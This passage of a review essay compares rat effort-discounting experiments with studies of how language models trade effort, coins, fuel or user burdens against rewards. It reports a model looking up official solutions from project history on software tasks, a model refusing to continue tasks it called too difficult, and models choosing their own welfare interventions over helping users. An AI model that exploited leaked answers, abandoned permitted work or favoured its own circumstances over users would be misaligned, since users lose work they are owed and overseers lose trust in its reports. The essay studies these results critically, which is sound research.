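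A higher effort setting can also change how a model solves a task, unlike a higher barrier, which makes a rat climb further by the same route. In the software repairs, the project's history sometimes contained the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 16 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75 per cent at a setting near the top. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at that higher setting fell from 77 to 59 per cent.

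Switching reasoning off can increase the total work an agent does. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 5.4 calls per task at low reasoning effort. With reasoning off, it averaged 21.5 calls and cost 4.6 times as much. An experimenter who counted only reasoning tokens would have recorded a decrease in effort.

The user spends time as well as money. Sun and colleagues valued waiting time at the average US wage, $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6-terra on one set of computer tasks, waiting made up more than 80 per cent of the total cost. Effort is as hard to separate from delay here as it is when a rat presses a lever.

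Sun and colleagues came closest to testing an effort choice when they let the models select their own effort level from a description of the task. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. Starting at the lowest level and moving to the highest only after a failed check worked better. For GPT-5.6-sol on the terminal tasks, this method succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when always using the highest level, and cost 17 per cent less. But it needs a reliable check, and the results show that models misjudge how much effort a task requires, which is different from being unwilling to make it.

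Some models, however, are trained to use fewer tokens. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 penalised it in training for exceeding a token budget, and the developers of Inkling trained it with a cost per token. Such a cost plays the same role as c in Verguts's equation. If a correct answer were worth 1 and a thousand tokens cost 0.01, another 5,000 tokens would be worth writing only if they raised the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Experiments would have to show whether a trained model comes close to following this rule, and Metoyer's agents are a reason not to assume that it does.

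### Do models prefer easier tasks?

Effort discounting predicts that an agent will choose the easier of two tasks that bring the same reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model, describes choices that suggest the opposite.

Anthropic generated 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real requests. It showed several of its models two tasks at a time, asked them to complete the one they preferred, and converted the choices into a ranking like those used in chess. A separate language model scored each task's difficulty from 0 (a one-word answer) to 10 (research). Mythos Preview's preferences correlated positively with difficulty, and more strongly than those of any other model tested.

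We can't conclude that the model likes effort, because the harder tasks were also more novel (a correlation of 0.76) and more complex (0.83). Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. One follow-up supports this interpretation. Mythos Preview liked inventing languages, but the task lost much of its appeal when Anthropic reduced it to writing a simple vocabulary list, though this change made the task both less work and less interesting.

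The difficulty scores are also the same for every model, although a task that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. Anthropic notes that the correlation with difficulty seems to grow with a model's capabilities. This may be because the more capable models found the difficult tasks less demanding, as people also choose a difficult task more readily when it doesn't slow them down much.

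Choosing a hard task and persisting with it are different. Several users inside Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had claimed a task was too difficult and refused to continue. Anthropic's automatic monitoring missed these cases, but the company thinks they may be more than isolated incidents. Bailey and colleagues made a similar distinction in their mice between starting work and keeping it up.

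A cleaner test would keep the subject and the payoff the same and vary only the amount of work, for example by offering a choice between correcting two pages of a document and correcting twenty. The experimenter could then start with equal rewards and titrate them, as Westbrook suggests for people.

### Rodent tasks without a climb

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tests language models on nine tasks from rodent laboratories, including a T-maze, a box with levers, a water maze with a hidden platform, and tests of memory and avoidance. The models see each apparatus as a grid of text characters and can move forward, turn left or right, or stay where they are. They are told to maximise reward but not how to get it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 86.7 per cent of trials on average, compared with 78.9 per cent for rodents, which is Bugaud's rough estimate from published experiments.

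None of the nine tasks, as Bugaud describes them, varies the effort needed for a reward. The T-maze has a reward in one arm and no barrier. The lever task copies a schedule in which a single press earns the reward. One maze imposes a penalty for each step, in place of the bright light and noise that make a real animal hurry, but Bugaud doesn't vary the penalty or set it against a larger reward. The benchmark measures whether a model can discover what to do, whereas the rats in Bardgett's experiment had learned that long before the first pellet was removed.

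An observer could easily mistake a failure to learn for an aversion to effort. GPT-4.1, for example, mostly chose to stay where it was and had no successes in an eight-arm maze, yet it made about three times as many model calls as its peers.

Adding a barrier to the T-maze would raise the same difficulty. By default, a model in CheeseBench can submit up to eight moves per call, so a detour of 27 steps takes at least four calls. If the experimenter allowed only one move per call, the same detour would take 27 calls. The path would be the same length, but the model would do far more computation to follow it.

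## Will a language model pay a cost in a simulated world?

A task like the barrier task for a language model needs a space the model can move through and a route that has a cost. Two experiments have both, and each uses a stated cost. In one, the model pays coins to enter a room of letters about its favourite topics, and in the other it spends fuel to drive around an animal.

### Four rooms of letters

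In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) examined whether models spend their time on the things they say they like. They asked three of Anthropic's models what they would like to talk about, using three open-ended questions sent 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often chose consciousness and understanding. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaned more towards AI and creativity.

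They then built a text environment with four rooms off a hallway and 20 letters in each room. The preferred room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks such as making lists, and criticism that belittled the model. Each session began with a tour that showed the model the opening words of every letter, much as Denk's rats made a forced trip into each arm before choosing. After that, the model could enter a room, read a letter, go back to the hallway or wait. It replied to every letter it read.

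In the free condition, the model could enter every room for free. In the cost condition, Tagliabue and Dung gave the model 200 coins to spend and introduced entry fees after the fourth letter: 20 coins for the preferred room, 10 each for coding and repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the reward condition, the model earned coins for entering a room, with 2 for the preferred room, 10 each for coding and repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism. Each model had ten sessions per condition, for a total of 90. The table gives the average share of letters that each model read in the preferred room.

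| Model | Free exploration | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Sonnet 4 looks the most sensitive to cost. Sonnet 3.7 showed no clear preference that the fees could have overcome, and it read exactly two letters in every room in four of its ten free sessions.

Under the fees, preferred letters fell from 42 to 36 per cent of the letters Opus 4 read, but their number rose from 4.6 to 6.0 per session. Opus 4 read more letters altogether, and the number from the room of criticism roughly doubled. It evidently added cheap letters without giving up expensive ones. Sonnet 4 read fewer preferred letters under the fees, 3.8 per session compared with 9.8 without them.

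### Why 25 per cent is hard to interpret

Tagliabue and Dung take a share of around 25 per cent, such as Sonnet 4's 28 per cent, as a sign of a strong preference, because the preferred room cost ten times as much as the cheapest. A model that chose only to save coins would almost never enter it. They warn against treating the result as chance, although a model choosing at random among the four rooms would also read about 25 per cent of its letters in each.

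But this only rules out a model that responds to nothing but the coins. A model that ignored both the coins and the letters would also end up near 25 per cent, and Sonnet 3.7's results of 26 and 27 per cent look like that. It is fairer to compare each model with its own free sessions. On that comparison, the fees clearly changed what Sonnet 4 did, though perhaps not by making the preferred room too expensive.

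The shares also include the four letters that each model read before the fees began. If Sonnet 4 chose those as it did in its free sessions, about 2.2 of them came from the preferred room. Of the 9.7 letters it read after the fees began, 1.6 would then have come from that room, or about 17 per cent, so the published 28 per cent may understate how far its choices shifted away from the room.

A bigger problem is that the model paid to enter a room, not for each letter it read, so a fee of 20 coins could cover one letter or all 20. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge this as a possible limitation, but point out that animal welfare researchers also require effort for access, for example by putting a weighted door in front of a feeding area. The rat's barrier works the same way, but Bardgett and colleagues set the number of pellets behind it, so they knew how much food each climb earned, whereas the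 models chose how long to stay in the room.

In one of Opus 4's sessions, the model finished with 198 coins. It had spent only 2, so it could not have paid the 20-coin fee, yet 36 per cent of the letters it read came from the preferred room. Two of Sonnet 3.7's sessions ended with 188 coins, so it had not paid the fee in those either. The preferred letters in these three sessions can't be used to measure willingness to pay, because the models read them without paying.

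Sonnet 4 seems to have misunderstood the fee. It often missed that one payment let it stay in a room and keep reading, and it sometimes paid to enter and then read nothing. It also misread the list of available actions and got stuck in loops. Confusion may therefore explain some of its fall from 55 to 28 per cent.

### What were the coins worth?

Climbing always takes energy from a rat, but the models' coins had no use except to pay for entry, and 200 of them would pay for ten visits to the preferred room. In 26 of the 28 sessions with a recorded final balance, the model finished with more than half its coins. Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. Tagliabue and Dung say that they never gave the models a reason to save or spend, and that the models might even have treated a cost as something good.

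The reward condition shows that useless coins can still attract a model. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes by repeatedly entering and leaving the room of criticism. At 20 coins per entry, that would take nearly 60 entries, but it read about six letters there. Opus 4 did this less, and in one session it stopped visiting rooms after writing that it should resist the temptation to accumulate coins. Tagliabue and Dung argue that if the models had been responding only to coins, all three would have collected as many as possible.

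Sonnet 4 responded differently to the same difference in coins in the two priced conditions. In both, a visit to the preferred room left the model 18 coins worse off than a visit to the room of criticism. Under the fees, it read almost the same number of letters in each, 3.8 in the preferred room and 3.6 in the room of criticism. When entry earned coins, it clearly favored criticism, reading 4.6 letters there and 2.5 in the preferred room. The near tie under the fees may therefore not indicate a stable indifference point of 18 coins.

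The experiment keeps several parts of the barrier task. The model knows its options, and the experimenter measures a baseline without costs, then puts a cost on the way to the option the model prefers. But Tagliabue and Dung used only one set of fees and didn't titrate them, so the results can't show the fee at which a model would switch.

They also introduced all four fees at once. Sonnet 4 may have left the preferred room because it cost 20 coins, because criticism cost only 2, or because the coin system itself disrupted its behaviour. Charging 10 coins for every room would help separate these explanations, as putting a barrier in both arms does for rats. If Sonnet 4 then went back to reading about 55 per cent of its letters in the preferred room, the presence of coins alone would not explain why it had left.

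### Driving around animals

In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), language models decide thousands of times whether to spend fuel to avoid an obstacle. A model drives two tractors on a simulated farm, collecting corn and taking it to a barn. When something blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it, swerve around it or take a much longer way round. Driving over an animal uses no extra fuel. Swerving usually uses 2 units of fuel, though about 22 per cent of swerves use none.

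A fresh copy of the model makes each decision with no memory of earlier ones, so it can't build up the habits that may distort a rat's choices. The field also contains rocks and hay bales as controls. Driving over a rock uses up 10 units of fuel and dents the tractor. A hay bale isn't alive, and driving over it doesn't harm the tractor.

Nine models each worked 30 shifts under a briefing that told them their team would be scored on crops, teamwork and morality, without defining morality or mentioning animals. The first two columns of numbers give the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal or bale under this briefing. The last column gives the share for animals when the briefing left out morality.

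| Model | Animals | Hay bales | Animals, no mention of morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
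| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

(Sonnet 5's run without the morality instruction is not comparable because its reasoning was effectively off.)

No model drove over more than about 1 per cent of rocks. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o mini drove over 162 of 164 animals because it couldn't interpret the menu or operate the tractor. It is weaker evidence that the models compared the prices, 2 and 10, because the briefing told them that rocks were worth steering around and they could have just followed that advice.

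The hay bales test whether a model that swerves for animals would swerve for any obstacle. Terra drove over most of the bales and almost none of the animals, so general caution can't explain its choices. Sol avoided nearly all of both, and wrote in its messages that it didn't want to damage the bales. We can't conclude from Sol's choices that it would give up more to avoid hitting an animal than to avoid hitting a bale.

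Offering a swerve that uses no extra fuel is equivalent to removing the barrier. Some models still drove over animals in these cases, so saving fuel can't have been their only reason. GPT-4o mini spared just two animals in 30 shifts, so it probably drove over nearly all of those it could have avoided without using extra fuel.

An animal the model spares can block the road again later. Terra and Sol met 24 to 30 animals per shift, while the models that drove over most animals met 5 or 6. When Brazilek and colleagues counted only the first encounter with each animal, no model's rate changed by more than 5.5 percentage points.

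### What happened when the price rose

Unlike Tagliabue and Dung, Brazilek and colleagues varied the cost, testing six models with swerves that used up to 8 units of fuel. Increasing the fuel needed for a swerve is like raising the height of the barrier in a barrier test.

Sonnet 5 responded most clearly to the cost of swerving, hitting 17 per cent of animals when a swerve cost 1 unit and 38.7 per cent when it cost 8. Terra also hit more animals as the cost rose, but it still avoided about 95 per cent at the highest cost. GPT-5 mini's rate hardly changed. Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Gemini all hit a larger share of animals at the highest cost than at the lowest, though their rates did not rise at every step.

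*HarvestBench* (2026) summarises these changes as elasticities, meaning the percentage increase in the share of animals driven over when the price rises by 1 per cent. The estimates in its abstract range from 0.09 to 1.69, and the effect of price was statistically significant for four of the six models. Sonnet 5's elasticity was about 0.5.

An elasticity can make a small change look large. Terra had driven over only 3 of 712 animals at the standard price, so a few more deaths multiplied its kill rate and gave it an elasticity above 1. The same model's elasticity was only −0.026 when calculated from the share of animals it spared. Both figures are correct, but they don't measure how much fuel Terra would give up to avoid an animal, because Terra never came close to being indifferent between saving fuel and sparing the animal.

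### Who gets the benefit?

Bardgett's rat eats the pellets it climbs for, whereas in *HarvestBench* the model spends fuel to benefit an animal in the simulation. A model that refuses to spend the fuel may be doing its assigned job of harvesting corn.

The results under different briefings support this interpretation. Without the instruction about morality, all six reasoning models in the comparison drove over at least 84 per cent of the animals, though avoiding them took the same amount of fuel. DeepSeek considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, noted that the briefing didn't mention a penalty, and drove over the pig. When a different briefing said that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, the share of animals that Sonnet 5 drove over fell from 19 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and Haiku's share fell from 7.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

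Swerving is as hard to interpret as refusing to swerve, because a model that swerves may value the animal or may be trying to score well on morality. Brazilek and colleagues say the models' written reasoning fits both explanations. Even text unrelated to animals can change how much a model appears willing to give up to spare them. Sonnet 5 drove over about 3 per cent of animals when the briefing left out a short section on the tractor's controls, and about 18 per cent when the briefing included it.

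The models may also be using some of the fuel to protect the farmer's property. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that models spare farm animals partly because they are worth money.

It also isn't clear that using the fuel was much of a sacrifice. Each tractor had enough to harvest the whole field while avoiding every animal, and none ran out. Only crops counted toward the score. Terra avoided almost every animal and still harvested more of its own corn than any other model, 5.7 of 6 crops per shift. A model has no information about these outcomes when it makes a single decision, and its briefing includes an instruction not to waste fuel, so 2 units may still count as a real loss in that decision. But the experiment provides no way to convert that loss into crops, which the model had to maximise.

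### What prices would find an indifference point?

In the *HarvestBench* data, Sonnet 5 drove over 17 per cent of the animals when a swerve used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7 per cent when it used 8, a rise of about 3.1 percentage points per extra unit. If the rate kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 50 per cent at about 12 units. This is a rough guess, because 12 units is outside the range anyone tested and the trend might change before then.

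Brazilek and colleagues tested swerves costing no more than 8 units because hitting a rock costs 10. If swerving cost more than 10, a model would lose less by hitting the rock, and doing so would no longer show that it had misunderstood the game. Raising the cost of hitting a rock to 50 units would solve this and let an experimenter test swerves at 12, 16, 24 and 40. These higher costs would be even more necessary for testing Terra than Sonnet 5, because Terra still spared nearly every animal at 8.

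GPT-4o mini has the opposite problem. If it drives over animals even when swerving uses no extra fuel, no fuel penalty for swerving will make it indifferent between the two. The experimenter would have to reward swerving with extra fuel, perhaps 2, 5 or 10 units, and find the amount at which the model spared half the animals.

Fuel would also have to limit the harvest. A trip to the nearest of the model's own crops takes about 21 units, so if a tractor could make only a few trips on a tank, 12 units of fuel would be worth a little over half a crop. The experimenter should then find separate indifference points for animals and bales. A model that would use up to 12 units to avoid hitting either one would be avoiding collisions in general. If it would use 12 for an animal but only 1 for a bale, the difference of 11 would reflect something specific to animals.

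An average of 50 per cent could still come from a model that always spares pigs and always drives over boars. As with the rats that had habenula damage, the experimenter would need to break down the average, here by looking for a switch point within each kind of animal, which takes many repetitions. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which tests models with stated rewards and penalties, used 11 levels of intensity, including zero, with 50 samples at each.

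The room experiment needs a simpler choice first, and then more prices. An experimenter could offer only the preferred room and the coding room, keep the coding room at 2 coins per letter, and charge 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 coins per letter in the preferred room. If the model read equally from both when a preferred letter cost 10 coins, the preference would be worth 8 coins per letter. The coins would have to be scarce and worth keeping, or that figure would be a poor measure of the preference. Experimenters could also avoid that problem by requiring work instead of coins. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models carry out the tasks they chose, which varied in length, and fitted a curve to the choices.

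A closer copy of Bardgett's procedure would keep the entry fee at 20 coins and shrink the reward. The paid room would start with eight letters on the model's favourite topics, and the free room would have two. After each paid visit, the experimenter would remove one letter from the paid room and tell the model how many were left. The point at which the model switched to the free room would show how many extra letters it needed to accept the fee.

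## At what stated price does a language model change its choice?

Some experiments give a language model coins or fuel to spend in a simulated world. A quicker method is to state a price in a single question, repeat the question at many prices, and look for the price at which most of the answers change. Researchers can collect hundreds of answers this way, enough to estimate an indifference point. But the costs are only stated, and they often fall on someone other than the model answering.

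### One point or a stated pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine language models play a number game. Each model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with the goal of getting as many points as possible. With no other conditions, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs. The experimenters then told the models that picking 3 would also bring a moment of pain. They graded the pain either from 1 to 10, with 10 as the worst imaginable, or with eight descriptions from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second experiment, 3 was painless and picking 2 brought pleasure, graded in the same two ways.

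A model that picks 2 instead of 3 to avoid the pain gives up one point, so the game measures how much stated pain offsets one point. The points stayed the same while the stated pain rose, just as a barrier can be raised in front of the same reward. The experimenters asked each question 50 times at each intensity and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the answers. The curve gives the probability of picking 3 at intensity x as 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx)). The indifference point is the intensity at which this probability is one half, x = −a/b.

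In the table, "switches" means that most answers moved from the option with the most points to the other option once the intensity was high enough. "Gradual" means that intensity shifted the answers without producing a clear switch.

| Model | Pain from 1 to 10 | Pain in words | Pleasure from 1 to 10 | Pleasure in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | switches | switches, then back at "excruciating" | switches | switches |
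| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | switches | switches | takes the points | takes the points |
| GPT-4o | switches | gradual | switches | switches, then splits evenly at "exhilarating" |
| GPT-4o mini | mostly avoids pain at every level | avoids pain | gradual | switches |
| Llama 3.1-405b | gradual | takes the points | gradual | nearly always takes the points |
| Claude 3 Opus | avoids pain | avoids pain or refuses to play | gradual | often refuses to play |
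| Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | avoid pain | avoid pain | take the points | take the points |

The ninth model, Llama 3.1-8b, barely responded to intensity and often picked 1, which earns fewer points than 2 and has no advantage over it.

The slope b shows how sharply a model switches its choice, because a logistic curve falls from 90 to 10 per cent over about 4.4/|b| units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's slope on the numerical pain scale was −2.79, so this fall took about 1.6 points of pain. The fall took 2.7 points for GPT-4o and 5.1 for Llama 3.1-405b. For Llama 3.1-8b it would take 40 points, which is more than the ten-point scale covers.

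The models that never switched are harder to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even the mildest pain, and Keeling and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it avoid anything that sounds harmful. But the game never offered more than one extra point for bearing the pain. Like the rats on SCH-23390 that refused to climb for eight pellets, Gemini may have an indifference point outside the range tested. Offering 10 or 100 points for the painful option would test this.

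The verbal scales were also hard to interpret. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs when the pleasure was "extremely intense" but in only 17 when it was "exhilarating", and some of its refusals mentioned addiction. The experimenters think some models didn't rank the words in the intended order. They also counted a refusal as a departure from maximising points, so they scored refusing intense pleasure the same way as accepting it. A drop in point-maximising choices as the pleasure intensifies is therefore poor evidence that Claude 3 Opus is attracted to pleasure.

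### From hermit crabs to language models

Keeling and colleagues adapted their game from research on animals. They cite, for example, a 2009 study in which Elwood and Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Fewer crabs left when the shell was of a kind they preferred. A simple reflex should drive a crab out of a good shell as readily as a poor one, so the difference suggests the crabs weighed the shock against the value of the shell. Other animals put up with more extreme temperatures to get tastier food.

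Some scientists treat such trade-offs as evidence, though not proof, that an animal feels pain. One argument is that the animal must combine different kinds of sensory information in one place. Another is that pain explains the same behaviour in humans, so it may be the best explanation in an animal with a similar nervous system. Keeling and colleagues say that neither argument applies easily to a language model, which receives both sides of the trade-off as text and has no nervous system. They present the game as a starting point for better tests, not as a test of sentience. They claim that some models represent in fine detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people.

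That is a reasonable reading of the sharp switches, though a crude rule, such as accepting pain up to 4 and no further, could also produce one. The game's wording assigns the pain to the model, but no one has shown that the model experiences any consequence. The crabs received real shocks, whereas a model that picks 3 receives no pain and no points it could use. Picking 2 also disobeys the stated goal, so a model that refuses to switch may only be following instructions.

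### The same choice inside a model

Newer models have superseded all nine of these, so the switch points describe systems that few people still use. The question of how a model makes the choice is less tied to a particular system. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) traced how the choice is made inside Gemma-2-9B-it, a small Google model, itself from 2024, whose internal computations researchers can record and alter.

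Gemma picked 3 when the question mentioned no pain, but almost never when 3 brought pain, whatever the intensity. Bianco and Shiller therefore couldn't trace a switch at a particular intensity, so they looked instead for information about pain and pleasure in Gemma's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. They examined the first 16 of its 42 layers.

A simple linear classifier could tell pain questions from pleasure questions perfectly, starting in the first two layers. This is unsurprising, since the questions contain the words "pain" and "pleasure", and a classifier that only counted words also did well. Intensity was also easy to read from the activations, most clearly in the middle and later of the layers examined. The researchers scored the classifiers on the same questions used to fit them, and claim only that the information is present.

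To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers added multiples of the difference between its average activations on pleasure questions and on pain questions while it processed a question. This changed how strongly the model favoured "2" over "3". The effect was largest at layer 14, in the output of attention, the mechanism that carries information from one part of a text to another. The effect seemed to depend on many small components together.

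This is better evidence than the classifiers provide, because changing the activations changed the preference. It doesn't show that the model weighs pain against points. Pain attached to 3 and pleasure attached to 2 are both reasons to pick 2, so it isn't obvious which way a shift from "pain" towards "pleasure" should move a model that was weighing them. The intensity can be read from the activations while avoidance stays constant, which fits a suggestion by Keeling and colleagues that safety training may hide a graded response. But the intensity is written in the question, so finding it in the activations may show only that the model has processed the question.

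### What is an hour of the user's time worth?

In *Cash or Comfort?*, the model acts as an assistant and must accept or decline an offer for a user, who bears the burden. The user might wait longer for an appointment, walk to a new location, go hungry until a late delivery arrives, or take an electric shock at some percentage of their pain tolerance.

To find how much a model would need to be paid to wait 60 minutes, the experimenters offered it 100 sums between €0.10 and €1,000, each about 10 per cent larger than the last, and asked about each sum five times. They fitted a logistic curve to its choices to estimate the payment it would accept half the time, which they call the price of inconvenience.

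| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Food 60 minutes late | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

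Most of the switches were sharp, so these prices usually mark a real change in the answers. Most exceptions were in the pain questions, where Gemini answered erratically and Mixtral refused whatever the price.

The prices themselves make less sense. A 5 km walk takes about an hour, so its price should be at least as high as that of an hour in a waiting room with snacks, but Mixtral and Claude priced the walk lower. GPT-4o's price for the walk was about four times its price for the wait, and Gemini's was nearly thirteen times. The experimenters say that only GPT-4o priced the two very differently, which is true in euros but not in proportion.

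An offer of money for waiting zero minutes works like the maze with the barrier removed. A model that weighs only money against time should always accept it, but every model rejected or undervalued a free offer in at least one of the four scenarios. Explanations from some models described money for nothing as suspicious. The same suspicion could affect offers with a real wait, in which case the price of an hour would partly reflect suspicion as well as the wait.

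Some models also tended to reject round numbers. DeepSeek often rejected €10, €100 and €1,000 for a wait but accepted sums close to them. A fitted curve smooths over this, but a titration that began at €10 could go wrong on its first step. When the experimenters asked the models to reason before answering, both problems shrank, but the boundaries became noisier and every model's price for a wait fell, with Mixtral's dropping from €7.95 to €0.55.

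The language of the question could matter more than any of the offer's terms. Llama accepted €0.96 for the hour when asked in English but refused every offer up to €1,000 when asked in Chinese. Wording effects need fuller treatment, but this one is large enough to cast doubt on any single price for Llama.

No user waited or walked, and the models neither received the money nor bore the burden.

### How much extra for the hotel club?

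Pricing burdens one at a time takes many questions. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated prices for six hotel room features at once. They described 480 rooms that differed in price, view, floor, access to the hotel's club, free minibar, guest smartphone and cancellation terms. They then paired the rooms at random and asked models to choose one room from each of the 240 pairs for a user.

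They assumed that a language model scores each room by adding up its weighted features, including price, and tends to pick the room with the higher score. They fitted a logit model, which uses the same logistic curve as above, to find the weights that best explain the choices. The willingness to pay for a feature is the price increase that cancels the feature's contribution to the score.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weight on club access was 9.94 and the weight on price was −13.25. Reusens and colleagues had rescaled every feature by its standard deviation, so the weights need converting back. Club access is either 0 or 1, in equal numbers, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The five room prices, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, have one of about HK$565.7. Gaining access therefore adds 9.94/0.5 = 19.88 to the score, and each extra Hong Kong dollar takes away 13.25/565.7 = 0.0234. The ratio is

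19.88 / 0.0234 ≈ 849.

Gemini should choose a hotel room with club access over an otherwise identical room without it until the extra charge reaches HK$849. Hotel guests in an earlier study, which Reusens and colleagues use for comparison, would pay HK$437 for club access. For a harbour view, the guests would pay HK$771, compared with only HK$264 for Gemini.

The same weights show how quickly a model's choices change around the indifference point and how much the order of the rooms matters. The last two columns below give the results of this arithmetic for the published weights.

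| Model | Price of club access | Price range over which the predicted choice goes from 90% to 10% | Effect of being listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HK$849 | about HK$190 | like costing HK$103 more |
| GPT-4o | HK$1,349 | about HK$800 | like costing HK$22 less |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$1,874 | about HK$2,120 | like costing HK$957 more |

Gemini switches its choice fairly sharply, GPT-4o gradually, and Llama hardly at all. The largest price difference between any two rooms was HK$1,600, so no pair could test Llama's figure of HK$1,874 directly. GPT-4o's preference for the second room was too small to be statistically significant. When Reusens and colleagues reran the study with each pair reversed, Gemini's price for club access was HK$725.

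The experimenters set the models to give their most probable answer and asked about each pair once, so the apparent randomness that these widths measure comes from whatever the weighted score fails to capture, not from choice noise in the usual sense. The score also has the linear form of a discount function, in which club access is worth the same amount of money in a cheap room as in an expensive one.

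In some conditions the models stopped trading features against price. When the question described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room, so its choices imply no finite price for any feature. When a company was paying, Gemini's calculated price for club access was HK$92,562. The formula divides by the estimated effect of price, which was close to zero, so this figure mostly shows that price barely affected Gemini's choices. Several smaller models tended to take the first room regardless of what it offered.

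As in *Cash or Comfort?*, the money and the stay belong to an imaginary user, so a model loses nothing by picking the more expensive room.

### Would a model put its own circumstances first?

Anthropic has asked its models to choose between changes to their own circumstances and benefits to other people. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, it started with what it calls welfare interventions, which are changes the model had suggested in interviews, such as having a say in its training. The model then compared each intervention with a situation in which Claude helped a user or prevented some harm, and said which it would prefer.

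Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless but had not directly trained them to have these preferences about their circumstances, so it compared the two to see how strong the preferences were. It also wanted to know whether a model's self-interest would override the values it was trained to hold, which would be worrying.

Mythos Preview chose the welfare intervention 83 per cent of the time when the alternative was saving a user several hours, and 12 per cent of the time when the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as a user receiving an insult. In the first comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the intervention 80 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 45 per cent of the time. In the second, the models ranged from 8 to 20 per cent.

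Anthropic wrote situations at three levels of importance but reports rates for Mythos Preview only at the lowest level. Those rates differ greatly between two kinds of cost, but they don't show how much help or harm it would take to change the model's choice.

The rates also depended on the wording. Anthropic's default question includes a sentence saying that it comes from the company's model welfare team. Without that sentence, Mythos Preview chose the intervention over minor help 59 per cent of the time. The card gives both 83 and 91 per cent for the default wording, and two of its numbers seem to be swapped. Judging by the other models, the rate was probably 83 per cent for the default wording and 91 per cent when the question added that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. Answers to any one version of the question were fairly stable. When Anthropic repeated a choice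 30 times with different phrasing and order, Mythos Preview departed from its own majority answer 8 per cent of the time.

### Larger stakes in the later cards

The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 comes closer to a graded price, using five levels of help and harm. The smallest harm was "a brief flicker of annoyance they'd forget within the hour", and the largest was an attack on critical infrastructure that would seriously hurt thousands of people. Anthropic asked each question in two forms, one about a single conversation and one about a policy for all Claude models and users.

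Opus 4.8 rarely accepted harm to others in exchange for a welfare intervention. It accepted ruining someone's day in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when the choice applied to a single conversation, and serious financial harm in 17 per cent when the choice applied as a policy. Any indifference point for harm seems to lie near the bottom of the scale.

Even when the help on offer was most valuable, Opus 4.8 chose the welfare intervention over helping 24 per cent of the time in a single conversation and 68 per cent of the time as a policy. The policy rate is above half, so even that much help didn't bring the model to indifference. These rates are averages over many interventions. The model gave the most weight to having its views on training considered and learning of its mistakes, and much less to memory or being able to end a conversation, so no single threshold would describe all of them.

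It is doubtful that the model was pursuing its own interests. In about half of the responses that chose a welfare intervention, it argued that the change would be good for users. When Anthropic excluded all responses that used this argument, the rate fell by only 4 per cent, and the company concludes that the argument wasn't driving the result. But removing about half of the welfare choices would have had a larger effect unless the filter also removed many choices that went the other way. A model may also have a reason that it doesn't write down.

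In a more informative follow-up experiment, Anthropic changed the question so that the intervention would benefit a different copy of the model. Opus 4.8 chose the intervention 46 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when the benefit was its own. The user bears the cost in both versions, and the overall rate barely depends on which copy benefits.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, was about as willing as Opus 4.8 to give up helpfulness, especially as a policy. It mentioned benefits to users much less often. But the intervention it chose most often was for Claude not to have the final say in high-stakes situations, which would be a surprising preference for a self-interested agent.

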